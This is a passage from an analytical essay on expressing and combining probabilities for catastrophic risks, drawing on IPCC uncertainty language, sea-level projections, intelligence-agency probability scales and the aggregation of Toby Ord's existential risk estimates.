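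The authors used their own judgement, not a model, to decide that 90% was too high, and moved down to the next main term on the scale. This raised the permitted chance of the truth lying outside the range to 34%, from 10%. The published likelihood therefore combines a record, a model and the authors' judgement.

They could instead have kept "very likely" and lowered the confidence. Dethier suggests that authors should lower the likelihood if they are fairly sure the missing uncertainty would weaken the finding, and lower the confidence if they don't know which way it would push the result. This seems right to me, because they know enough to correct the number only in the first case. IPCC authors haven't followed any such rule consistently.

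### Two answers on sea-level rise

Engineers who build sea walls need to know how far the sea will rise by 2100. Scientists can project some causes fairly well, such as the expansion of warming water, but the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica are much harder to project. By 2019, satellites had observed them for only about 25 years, and most models leave out some of the ways the ice sheets might break up.

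For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues therefore asked 22 experts, whom they tested and weighted using Cooke's method. At two-day workshops in the United States and Britain, the experts estimated how much snow would build up on each ice sheet, how much ice would flow into the sea, and how much would melt and run off. They made these estimates for warming of 2°C and of 5°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100.

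They also estimated how likely extremes were to occur together. If ice flow and melting in Greenland were independent, melting would have a 5% chance of exceeding its 95th percentile even when ice flow exceeded its own. But strong warming could drive both, making that chance higher. Allowing for such links raised the estimates of sea-level rise by roughly 15%.

For the 5°C world, the experts' combined median was 51 centimetres of sea-level rise from the ice sheets alone, with a 5% chance of more than 178 centimetres. After Bamber and colleagues adjusted the experts' figures to make them comparable with the IPCC's Fifth Assessment, the 83rd percentile was 94 centimetres, against the IPCC's 35.

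For the Sixth Assessment, the IPCC's sea-level authors had four sets of ice-sheet projections. Two came from groups of models that include only processes which scientists can project with at least medium confidence. Another came from a model in which tall ice cliffs at the coast collapse one after another once the floating ice in front of them has gone. The fourth came from Bamber's experts. With very high emissions, the IPCC gives these figures for the total rise by 2100, compared with the average for 1995–2014:

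| Basis for the ice sheets | Median | 17th to 83rd percentile | How the IPCC grades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-understood processes | 0.77 m | 0.63–1.02 m | Likely, medium confidence |
| Collapsing ice cliffs | 0.99 m | 0.82–1.19 m | Low confidence |
| Structured expert judgment | 1.01 m | 0.70–1.61 m | Low confidence |
| All of these together | 0.88 m | 0.63–1.61 m | Low confidence, no likelihood |

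The bottom row is a probability box, an envelope that the sea-level team drew around the four distributions instead of pooling them. Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), who include members of the team, explain the method in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*. The box's range runs from the lowest of the four 17th percentiles to the highest of the four 83rd percentiles, so all four distributions give at least a 66% chance that the rise will fall inside it. The team still didn't call this range "likely", because they had low confidence in two of the four distributions. They also gave no likelihood for the 5th to 95th percentile range, 0.5 to 2.3 metres. They gave no "very likely" range at all, because the poorly understood processes could add so much.

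They had low confidence in the expert figures because some experts may have allowed for processes that nobody can yet quantify well, and because nobody had examined the experts' reasoning in detail. The second reason is fair, although Bamber and colleagues did ask the experts to name and rank the processes they thought most important. The first is also an argument for using experts, who are useful here largely because they can allow for things that the models omit. Omitting collapsing cliffs, for example, is part of why a model gives a narrower range.

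Models of the better-understood processes give at most a 17% chance that the sea will rise by more than 1.02 metres. The experts' median is 1.01 metres, so they give a chance of almost 50%. Suppose a planner could spend £20 million on a higher wall that would prevent £100 million of damage if the rise exceeds 1.02 metres. The wall is worth building if the chance of that is above 20%, so she would build it if she used only the experts' figure but not if she used only the models'. Taking the models' figure as 17%, she should reject the wall only if she gives the experts less than about a tenth of the weight. Low confidence in the experts' figures is a reason to give them less weight, but she would have to distrust them a great deal to justify ignoring them.

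She could easily make the mistake of ignoring them, because "likely" in the top row covers only the processes in those models. According to another part of the chapter, a "likely" range leaves up to a 16% chance of a higher rise. That limit applies to the total rise only if the omitted processes add little.

For the high end, the IPCC described a scenario in which the floating ice in front of Antarctica's Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers breaks up this century and Greenland melts faster than the models predict. The breakup could set off the collapse of the ice cliffs behind. The IPCC said it couldn't robustly quantify the likelihood of such a rise before 2100. But it had high confidence that the sea will pass 1.02 metres over centuries to millennia in any future with continued warming, so the main uncertainty is when this will happen.

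These figures were deliberately published in the main table. Kopp and colleagues report that the IPCC left rapid ice loss out of the projection tables in its first three assessments because it considered a large Antarctic contribution this century improbable. National and local planners often take their numbers from such tables and simplify them further, so a warning in the surrounding text may never reach the people who design sea walls.

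A risk portfolio could treat AI in the same way. Under the IPCC's rules, the tournament medians of 0.38% and 3% for extinction from AI would get no likelihood, and probably no confidence level, because the evidence is limited and agreement is low. A planner could still list them in a separate column marked "low confidence", with the reasons. That would be better than leaving the row blank or putting 3% beside the asteroid estimate without comment.

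### How authors and readers use the words

Even the IPCC sometimes blurs low confidence and low likelihood. A chart in its Synthesis Report labels the 83rd percentile of the low-confidence sea-level projections a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline". But for 2100, the experts' distribution gives a 17% chance of a rise above that line, which is too high to count even as "very unlikely". With this label, the IPCC described the probability as small, although its sea-level scientists had doubted whether anyone could work it out.

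The same term can also change its meaning between reports. For sea level, the Fifth Assessment Report used the 5th to 95th percentiles of the model results as the "likely" range, which left room for errors in the models. The Sixth Assessment Report used the 17th to 83rd percentiles, so the two "likely" ranges make different allowances for error.

Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* examines how authors applied the framework in the IPCC's special reports. He notes that the IPCC had not updated it since 2010, despite complaints that Fifth Assessment authors used it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear. Dethier, drawing on this work, reports that authors working on different parts of an assessment relate confidence to likelihood in substantially different ways. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* adds that confidence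 levels often rest on expert judgment rather than on a repeatable process. It recommends basing them on systematic reviews where these exist.

Even when authors use the terms consistently, some readers misjudge them. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment describes a 2014 study by Budescu and colleagues, who collected 10,792 responses in 24 countries. Lay readers took statements of high likelihood to mean lower probabilities than intended, and statements of low likelihood to mean higher ones, even when the researchers showed them the IPCC's definitions. Readers of a portfolio written in words would therefore overestimate the probability of rare dangers and underestimate that of nearly certain ones, so the risks would seem closer in likelihood than they are.

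Mastrandrea and colleagues point out that readers may also interpret a term differently depending on how bad the outcome is. A reader might take "unlikely" to mean one probability for a wet summer and another for a flood that kills thousands. This is especially awkward in a portfolio, where the rows differ widely in severity.

### What the two grades mean together

A deeper problem is what kind of probability a likelihood is. The Sixth Assessment's estimate of how much people warmed the planet by 2010–2019 is a good example. Dethier compares it with the three studies behind it:

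| Source | Warming due to people |
|---|---|
| Ribes and colleagues | 0.89–1.17°C |
| Gillett and colleagues | 0.92–1.30°C |
| Haustein and colleagues | 0.94–1.22°C |
| IPCC, "likely" | 0.8–1.3°C |

The studies all give 90% ranges, but these don't all mean the same thing. Ribes and colleagues used Bayesian statistics, so 90% is a degree of belief that the true value lies in the range. Gillett and colleagues used classical statistics, so 90% means that if scientists used the method many times, about 90% of the ranges would contain the true value. The IPCC took the narrowest range, in tenths of a degree, that covered all three studies' ranges.

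Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood is a score for how well a statement fits the evidence, according to the best methods available, rather than a frequency or a belief. "Likely, with high confidence" then means that the statement scores at least 66% by those methods and that the IPCC authors trust the methods. On this reading, the 66% is evidence for a planner's own probability, so she has to decide how far to believe it before she calculates expected losses.

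Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill propose a way to use the probability and confidence grades together. They start from an apparent conflict between two findings in the IPCC's 2013 report on climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC had high confidence that climate sensitivity was likely to be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, but only medium confidence that it was very unlikely to exceed 6°C. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so the first finding implies that the chance of more than 6°C can't be above 34%. The IPCC therefore seems to have had both high and medium confidence about the same outcome.

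The three argue that there is no conflict, because confidence belongs to the probability and not to the outcome. It is easier to be confident that a chance is below 34% than that it is below 10%. They would have authors collect the probability distributions that might be right and sort them by plausibility. Suppose there are five, and these are the chances they give to more than 6°C:

| Plausibility | Chance of more than 6°C |
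|---|---|
| Most plausible | 0%, 9% |
| Fairly plausible | 4%, 15%, 30% |

At medium confidence, the range comes from the top row alone and is 0–9%, or "very unlikely". At high confidence, it comes from both rows and is 0–30%, or "unlikely". The higher the confidence, the larger the set of distributions and the wider the range.

This lets the planner use the narrow range when designing a footpath that is cheap to move, and the wide one when choosing the site of a nuclear power station. It also explains why the sea-level table gives lower confidence to the range of 0.63 to 1.61 metres than to the range of 0.63 to 1.02. The lower confidence reflects doubts about the processes that might push the sea to the upper end. The rise is still at least as likely to fall in the wider range, because it contains the narrower one.

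*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* objects that the proposal has no suitable distributions to start from. Published estimates of climate sensitivity often rest on one line of evidence, such as ancient climates or recent warming, so none of them represents what anyone should believe given all the evidence. These estimates should be combined, and a range drawn around them can miss what the combined evidence implies. Suppose two independent lines of evidence each, on its own, cut the chance of a very low sensitivity from 50% to 10%. Multiplicative pooling then gives about 1.2%, but a range drawn around the separate estimates would still give 10%.

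The paper also argues that nobody has a principled way to sort distributions by plausibility. Under the proposal, authors can raise their confidence just by widening the range, without new evidence, so confidence can't be Keynes's weight of evidence, although Helgeson and his colleagues compare the two.

The point about partial evidence is strong for climate sensitivity but weaker for sea level, where Bamber's experts could draw on everything they knew about the ice sheets. It is weaker still for AI, where most published figures are somebody's overall opinion. Sorting the estimates by plausibility remains a problem in every case. To say with medium confidence that the risk of extinction through AI is below 1%, a planner would have to count the superforecasters' median among the most plausible estimates and leave out the AI experts' median. That takes the same judgment as deciding how much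 weight to give each group when pooling their estimates.

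## Stating probability and confidence as intelligence agencies do

Intelligence agencies also grade probability and confidence separately. They rarely have long records or tested models, so most of their probabilities are judgments, like most figures for AI risk.

Intelligence agencies' scales for stating probability grew out of a misunderstanding. In March 1951, American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

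Kent drew up a chart of five terms, from "almost certain" (about 93%) to "almost certainly not" (about 7%), each with a margin of error. The lowest term covered 2% to 12%, and the chart had no term for smaller probabilities above zero. He reserved the word "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted analysts to use it without an adjective so that readers would know to make contingency plans. A risk portfolio describes such events with scenarios instead of assigning them probabilities.

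Some of Kent's colleagues laughed at the chart. Others, whom he called the "poets", thought it gave language a bogus precision, and Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. The misunderstandings continued. In 1961 a military planner estimated that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good.

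### The American and British scales

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American agencies, now requires a standard vocabulary. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, offers two sets of terms and strongly encourages analysts not to mix them. The British scale comes from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

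| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
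| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |

ODNI has since amended the directive to set up an independent ombuds and require annual training, but has not changed the scale. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list of the public directives, showed no replacement in July 2026. This is weak evidence that none exists, since the list also omits the amendments.

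US and British terms don't quite match. An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The British scale also leaves gaps between its ranges and has no term for a 50% chance.

British analysts use words because most of their judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% might look more precise than it is. A numerical range such as "between 1% and 10%" is less precise than 55% but still means the same thing to every reader.

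### Why confidence gets its own sentence

ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. According to a National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released in 2024, sentences containing both had confused senior officials.

An analyst who writes "We assess with low confidence that an attack is likely" means that the chance of an attack is 55–80% and that her evidence is thin. A reader might instead lower the probability to allow for the low confidence, and conclude that an attack is unlikely. Kent had noticed a similar problem with "we believe it likely". If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, a literal reader would multiply them and get 56%. Under ODNI's rule, the analyst would write, "An attack is likely. Our confidence in this judgment is low, because it relies on one source." The IPCC, by contrast, often states a likelihood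 and a confidence level in a single sentence. A portfolio can keep them separate by giving each its own column.

The agencies are less clear about what confidence measures. ODNI bases confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well the analysts understand the subject. British analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the situation is. Their rating can therefore also indicate how easily the judgement might change.

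Confidence can describe how good the evidence is or how stable the probability is. Suppose a reliable spy in a president's office reports that the president hasn't decided whether to invade a neighbour. The evidence is excellent, but the probability of an invasion could double tomorrow. An analyst would report high confidence if grading the evidence, but low confidence if grading stability. A planner who is told that confidence is low needs to know which is meant, because better sources would help if the evidence is weak, but she can only keep watching if the probability is unstable.

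According to the National Intelligence University's paper, which covers the period up to April 2019, American agencies disagreed about the criteria for confidence levels and seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The paper adds that the same evidence determines both probability and confidence, so some combinations make no sense. In its example, an analyst can't say that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow and also report low confidence.

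That is right for a prediction of war, but it doesn't carry over to rare events. An analyst with no sources in Sylvania can reasonably say there is almost no chance of an invasion tomorrow, because on any given day hardly any country invades another. But a single report of troops at the border could raise her probability a hundredfold. Many rows in a portfolio of catastrophes are like this, so the portfolio has to allow for low probabilities held with low confidence.

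*From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* (Jackisch, 2026), a paper from the methodology lab of Germany's foreign intelligence service, proposes a way to use confidence in such cases. The analyst starts from the base rate (how often comparable events have happened) and moves further towards her own estimate the more confident she is. If the base rate is 2% and her own estimate is 20%, low confidence might let her move a quarter of the way and report 6.5%, while high confidence might let her move three quarters of the way and report 15.5%. The result is a single number that a minister can use. However, the method needs a base rate, and there is no agreed one for an AI catastrophe.

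### The origin of COVID-19

American agencies have disagreed for years about whether the first person with COVID-19 caught it from an animal or through a research-related accident. The answer matters to a planner dividing money between laboratory safety and controls on the wildlife trade.

ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, based on information up to August 2021, explains why most agencies had low confidence. Analysts reviewed the individual reports and found that most were consistent with both a natural and a laboratory origin. Evidence that is equally probable under both explanations does not change the odds between them. For example, several researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell ill in autumn 2019, but ODNI (2023) noted that their symptoms could have had many causes.

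The agencies therefore had to rely largely on general considerations, which they weighed differently. Those favouring a natural origin pointed out that earlier coronavirus outbreaks had come from animals and that far more farmers, hunters and traders than laboratory workers handle animals. Those favouring an accident pointed to risky research on coronaviruses in the city where the first known cases appeared.

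The agencies' most recent public positions are as follows:

| Agency | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Natural | Low (as of 2021) |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation | Laboratory-associated | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory-associated | Low |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Research-related | Low |
| One unnamed agency | Undecided | None given |

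The confidence levels for the FBI and the Energy Department come from ProPublica. The CIA was undecided until January 2025. CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak* reports that the agency changed its position after a fresh analysis, without any new intelligence.

This change could have been tiny, even though it sounds like a reversal. If there are just two explanations, "more likely" means only that the probability is above 50%, so the CIA might have moved from 50% to 51%. Two agencies that favor opposite explanations could be only two percentage points apart.

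Suppose "more likely" means anything from 50% to 80%, and the undecided agency is at 50%. An equally weighted average of the nine bodies' probabilities for a laboratory origin could then range from 33% to 60%. A planner can't narrow that range by counting agencies, because they were mostly interpreting the same evidence. She would learn more if each agency published a numerical probability.

Most of the agencies also broke ODNI's rule against stating confidence and probability in the same sentence when they assessed "with low confidence" that the virus "probably was not genetically engineered".

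Readers also can't tell from a confidence level whether anyone put pressure on the analysts. The Washington Examiner's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory* reports that in June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, released hundreds of pages of internal documents to support her accusation against Anthony Fauci, formerly the US government's best-known infectious disease scientist. To judge such a dispute, readers need the reasoning behind each assessment.

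### How accurate the forecasts are

Analysts can forecast well, at least on ordinary questions. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made over about six years. The forecasts had very good calibration and discrimination, and senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling which events would happen.

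In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) warned against comparing this result with earlier studies in which experts had done badly. Analysts largely choose what to forecast in their reports, while researchers usually set the questions in a tournament, so the Canadian questions might have been easier. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found no support for easy topics being the main reason for the good results. Of its 3,622 forecasts, the researchers could convert only 2,013 into numbers and score them. Those were again well calibrated, but underconfident. Analysts are underconfident if, for example, events they call 75% likely happen 85% of the time.

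Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't track the accuracy of their forecasts. Analysts have a reason to prefer this, since numbers make their mistakes easy to count.

The Canadian results also provide little evidence about forecasts of rare disasters. In one forecast that Policy Options quotes, the analysts wrote that it was "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to launch a war within six months. Forecasts in tenths can't show whether analysts can tell 1% from 0.01%. Finer forecasts wouldn't have helped much with so few cases. If all 2,013 forecasts had concerned dangers with a 1 in 10,000 chance, there would have been an 82% chance that none happened. That would also have been the most likely result if the chance had been 1 in a million.

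### What the words lose

The terms still mean different things to different people. Wark's survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's article, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms. Later researchers found that even one person may use the same phrase for different probabilities. A standard scale helps only if writers follow it and readers know it.

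Even when everyone follows the scale, rounding loses information. In Friedman and colleagues' rounding test, forecasts became less accurate even when rounded to the bands that American analysts are supposed to use. The forecasters had therefore been making finer distinctions than the words allow, and those distinctions had made their forecasts more accurate.

A former analyst reaches the opposite conclusion in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*. He writes that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he wrote and edited used ODNI's framework, and that four bands would be easier to use than seven. Four bands may suit a hurried phone call to a minister, but his account isn't evidence that analysts can't make finer distinctions, and fewer bands would make rounding errors larger.

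For rare catastrophes, the usual measure of accuracy hides most of the damage from rounding. Researchers often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says f, her average score is worse than a perfect forecaster's by

(f − p)²

Rounding 45% to 32.5%, the middle of the American "unlikely" band, gives a squared error of 0.125², or about 0.016. Rounding one in a million to 3%, the middle of the lowest band, gives a squared error of about 0.0009. The first squared error is about 17 times as large, although the second rounding overstates the risk by a factor of 30,000.

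### The bottom of the scale

An error of that size can't affect many intelligence reports, which mostly concern events that are reasonably likely. In a portfolio of catastrophes, it could affect most of the rows. Here is how the American, British and IPCC scales would label some of the estimates for this century:

| Estimate | US term | UK term | Narrowest IPCC term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction through AI, AI experts: 3% | Almost no chance | Remote chance | Extremely unlikely |
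| Extinction through AI, superforecasters: 0.38% | Below the scale | Remote chance | Exceptionally unlikely |
| Existential catastrophe through nuclear war, Ord: 0.1% | Below the scale | Remote chance | Exceptionally unlikely |
| Existential catastrophe through asteroids or comets, Ord: 0.0001% | Below the scale | Remote chance | Exceptionally unlikely |

On the British scale, a 3% risk and a one-in-a-million risk are both a "remote chance". If each disaster would kill 10 million people, the expected deaths are 300,000 and 10. A minister who saw only the labels might divide money equally between the two risks. The American scale has no term for the smaller risk, so an analyst using it would probably call both "remote" as well. ODNI asks analysts to consider alternative outcomes when an improbable event could have a large impact, but this produces a scenario, not a more precise probability.

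The IPCC's lowest band covers probabilities up to 1%, so its terms separate the 3% risk from the one-in-a-million risk but put the 0.38% risk in the same band as the one-in-a-million risk. The lowest band in the UK's National Risk Register covers everything under 0.2%, so it also groups very different probabilities together.

These bands are a problem because they run down to zero. If a planner reads a band from a to b as its geometric midpoint, √(ab), her figure can be too high or too low by a factor of at most √(b/a). That factor is 1.5 for the American "unlikely" band, 20–45%, but it grows without limit as a approaches zero.

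A scale for rare catastrophes should therefore have bands of equal ratio. Bands that each span a factor of ten keep the error to about 3.2, close to the factor of three by which Ord thinks his own estimates could easily be wrong. They might look like this:

| Probability this century | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3 to 1 in 30 | AI (Ord) |
| 1 in 30 to 1 in 300 | Extinction through AI (experts and superforecasters) |
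| 1 in 300 to 1 in 3,000 | Nuclear war, climate change (Ord) |
| 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 30,000 | Supervolcanoes, natural pandemics (Ord) |
| 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 300,000 | None of Ord's entries |
| 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 3 million | Asteroids and comets (Ord) |
| Below 1 in 3 million | Stellar explosions (Ord) |

The last band can stay open-ended in most portfolios, because at that level the chance of a mistake in the argument usually matters more than the calculated figure.

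Even these bands lose information. The experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% fall in the same band, although they differ by a factor of eight, and Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics falls exactly on a boundary. The planner should therefore print the number alongside the band and use the bands mainly for charts. She should also show when an estimate covers several bands. The middle half of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave between 0.25% and 12% for extinction, a range that covers three bands.

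A finer scale is meant to preserve differences between probabilities that the evidence supports, such as those based on asteroid counts, and to show how wide the range is where there is little evidence. It doesn't make anyone better at judging small probabilities.

Confidence then needs its own column. The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried something similar in 1976, when its analysts gave a percentage for the probability of a judgment and a letter for their confidence in the source material. The agency dropped the experiment, but the format suits a portfolio well, especially if each letter has a short note on whether it refers to the quality of the evidence or to how easily the estimate could change.

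Any warning about a table's figures should be in the table itself. Kent's office once had to publish figures on how another country might divide nuclear material it had not yet produced among weapons that did not yet exist. In case someone separated the tables from the text, the office printed across them in red that the figures were based on assumptions and that nobody should use them without the accompanying cautions.

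## Adding different risks together

Readers will add up the rows of a table even if it has a red warning across it, and they often have good reason to. One minister wants to know the chance that at least one of the risks will occur, another wants to know how many emergencies to expect, and the treasury wants to know how much money to set aside. These require three different calculations, and only the first usually depends on how often the risks occur together.

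### Three sums

Suppose a shopkeeper owns three shops, with a 10%, 20% and 30% chance of flooding next year. A flood would cost her £500,000 at the first shop, £100,000 at the second and £50,000 at the third.

If three shops have flood probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the expected number of flooded shops is the sum, 0.6. Each shop adds 1 to the count if it floods and 0 if it stays dry, so its expected contribution is its probability of flooding. These expected contributions can be added whether or not the floods are linked.

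The expected loss is £50,000 + £20,000 + £15,000, or £85,000. This total doesn't depend on links between the floods either, as long as a flood at one shop doesn't change the cost of a flood at another. If she could normally move stock from a flooded shop to a dry one, a flood at all three at once would cost more than three separate floods, and she would need to know how often that happens.

The three probabilities alone don't determine the chance that at least one shop floods. If the shops stand at different heights on one river, any flood that reaches a higher shop also reaches the lower ones, so the chance is 30%, the same as for the lowest shop. If no two shops ever flood in the same year, the chance is 60%, the sum of the three.

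It can't lie outside those limits. The likeliest flood is enough by itself, so the chance of at least one can't be lower than 30%. It can't be higher than the sum, because the sum counts every outcome with a flood at least once, and outcomes with two or three floods more than once. No probability can exceed 1, so for events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

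If the floods are independent, all three shops stay dry with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 50.4%, so the chance of at least one flood is 49.6%. In general,

P(at least one) = 1 − Π(1 − p)

where Π means that you multiply together the values of 1 − p for all the events. For small risks, this is almost the same as adding. If the probabilities sum to S, the formula gives at least S − S²/2, so for a sum of 1% the difference is at most 0.005 percentage points.

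### Ord's total

Ord's table has eight human-caused entries. Here is what they come to, first with his 10% for AI and then with 1%:

| Chance of at least one | AI at 10% | AI at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound (the largest entry) | 10% | 3.3% |
| If the risks are independent | 17.8% | 9.6% |
| Upper bound (the sum) | 19.0% | 10.0% |

Ord gives a total of 1 in 6, or 16.7%. In their interview, Wiblin and colleagues introduced it as the sum of the entries, but the entries add up to 1 in 5.3, which rounds to 1 in 5.

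Independence and rounding are enough to explain the difference. If the risks are independent, the total is 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6. The entries are rounded too, and if Ord's unrounded figure for AI were 8.7%, the independent total would be exactly 1 in 6. He may also have allowed for overlap between categories, or for wars that would make several catastrophes likelier, and either would bring the total below the sum. The table doesn't show which of these he had in mind, but it hardly matters, because the bounds differ by less than a factor of two and Ord thinks any single entry could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

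The natural risks, about 1 in 10,000 together, barely change this total. If "about 1 in 10" for AI means anything from 9.5% to 10.5%, the rounding error can be 50 times as large as all the natural risks combined. The same thing happens when engineers add accident rates for nuclear power stations. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations* (2021) gives the example of adding a yearly accident rate of 1 in 10 million to one of 1 in 10,000. The result is 1.001 in 10,000, which is practically the same as the larger rate.

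The total for natural risks has better support, too, because the argument from humanity's long survival covers even hazards that nobody has discovered. No such record exists for new technologies, so he adds a separate guess of 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-caused risks, which is about 330 times the natural total.

Adding a well-measured risk to a poorly measured one is valid, but the total is only as reliable as its least reliable large term. Lowering the AI entry from 10% to 1% nearly halves Ord's total. Even then, the total would not be well supported, because most of the remaining 9.6% would come from engineered pandemics and from the "other" and "unforeseen" categories, which also rest on judgment.

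The upper bound is useful for checking other people's totals. Aird records that participants at the 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median of 19% for human extinction by 2100. The medians he lists for seven separate causes, from AI to nuclear terrorism, add up to only 13.6%. These answers would be inconsistent if they came from one person and the list were complete. But the participants may have had other causes in mind, and medians from a group don't have to satisfy the bound.

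### One event in two categories

Suppose that in any given year a harbour has a 4% chance of closing because of high wind alone, a 3% chance because of heavy rain alone and a 2% chance because of a storm with both. A wind specialist will correctly report 6%, and a rain specialist will correctly report 5%. Adding them gives 11%, but the harbour has only a 9% chance of closing, because both specialists counted the storm. The general rule is

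P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Counting the storm's single harbour closure twice makes all three sums wrong, including the expected number of closures and the expected loss, which come out too high. Links between separate floods do not affect all three.

The IAEA avoids the problem in its wind and rain example by using three categories that can't overlap: wind without rain, rain without wind, and both. This works well for two hazards but becomes unmanageable as more are added, because n hazards have 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations. Ord's eleven entries would need 2,047 categories. It is simpler to file each event under whatever started it, as with the cyber attack on the water company, and give separate categories only to the combinations that matter most.

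The scope of the AI entry is especially unclear. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* distinguishes five kinds of catastrophe that Ord's 10% might include. In one, an AI system obeys a power-hungry person, which could also be one of the "dystopian scenarios" in Ord's category of other human-caused risks. In another, an AI system works as intended but upsets the balance between nuclear powers, which could also be counted under nuclear war.

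Suppose that cases that could belong to either of two rows make up one percentage point of risk. The sum will be a point too high if both rows include them, and a point too low if each row's author assumed that the other had covered them. A planner should therefore write down what each row excludes as well as what it includes. When a newly identified danger gets its own row, the planner also has to subtract its share from the "unforeseen" row.

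### Causes that raise several risks at once

Classifying events by what started them works less well for slow background causes. The online encyclopedia entry *compound existential risk* gives the example of climate change raising international tensions, which sets off a race to build AI. An AI catastrophe that resulted from this race would be classified under climate change, and many disasters could be classified under war.

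A better layout gives background causes their own columns. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a major war over the next twenty years, and that war would make both an engineered pandemic and a national power failure more likely:

| | No war (80%) | War (20%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| National power failure | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| At least one | 9.75% | 51% | 18% |
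| Both | 0.25% | 9% | 2% |

The planner treats the two disasters as independent within each column, where that is more plausible, and then weights the columns by 80% and 20%. If she had treated them as independent overall, she would have got a 19% chance of at least one disaster and a 1% chance of both. The common cause barely changes the chance of at least one but doubles the chance of both. Someone planning hospital supplies for a pandemic during a power failure therefore needs the columns more than someone who only wants the total.

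Two other mistakes would distort the total more. Without the war, the chance of at least one disaster would be 9.75%, so the war accounts for about 8 of the 18 percentage points. A planner who gave war its own row and added those 8 points again would get 26%. If the pandemic and power specialists had both assumed peace, adding their estimates would give only 10%.

The contributions of different background causes can't be meaningfully added either. Ord thinks eliminating all the problems of climate change would lower existential risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, partly by easing international tensions. Some of that reduction overlaps with what he attributes to great-power war, so preventing both would lower risk by less than the sum of the two figures.

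To find how much of the total risk involves a shared weakness, a planner has to weight the weakness's share of each risk by the size of that risk. In an example from the IAEA, a component is involved in 10% of a reactor's earthquake risk and 40% of its risk from internal faults. Earthquakes make up 80% of the total risk, so the component's share is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40%, or 16%, rather than the 25% a simple average would give.

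Combinations can also be dangerous when neither event would be a catastrophe by itself. Ord doubts that these add much to existential risk, because two independent events with a 1 in 100 chance each have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of both happening. He accepts that a strong enough link between them would change this. In 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from the power grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. As with the hospital's basement generator, treating the two failures as independent would have given far too low a probability of both happening. The IAEA's *Safety Assessment of Nuclear Installations Against Combinations of Hazards* (2026) describes current practice for assessing such combinations, but engineers still need detailed guidance on how to do it.

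### Catastrophes that can happen only once

Adding probabilities overstates the total risk when one event would end the exposure to the others. Suppose an island holds the last colony of a rare seabird. Over the next fifty years, disease has a 30% chance of reaching the island and rats have a 40% chance, and either would wipe out the colony. These add up to 70%, but if the two are independent, the chance of losing the colony is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58%. The sum is 12 percentage points too high because it counts the cases where both would arrive twice, although the colony can be lost only once.

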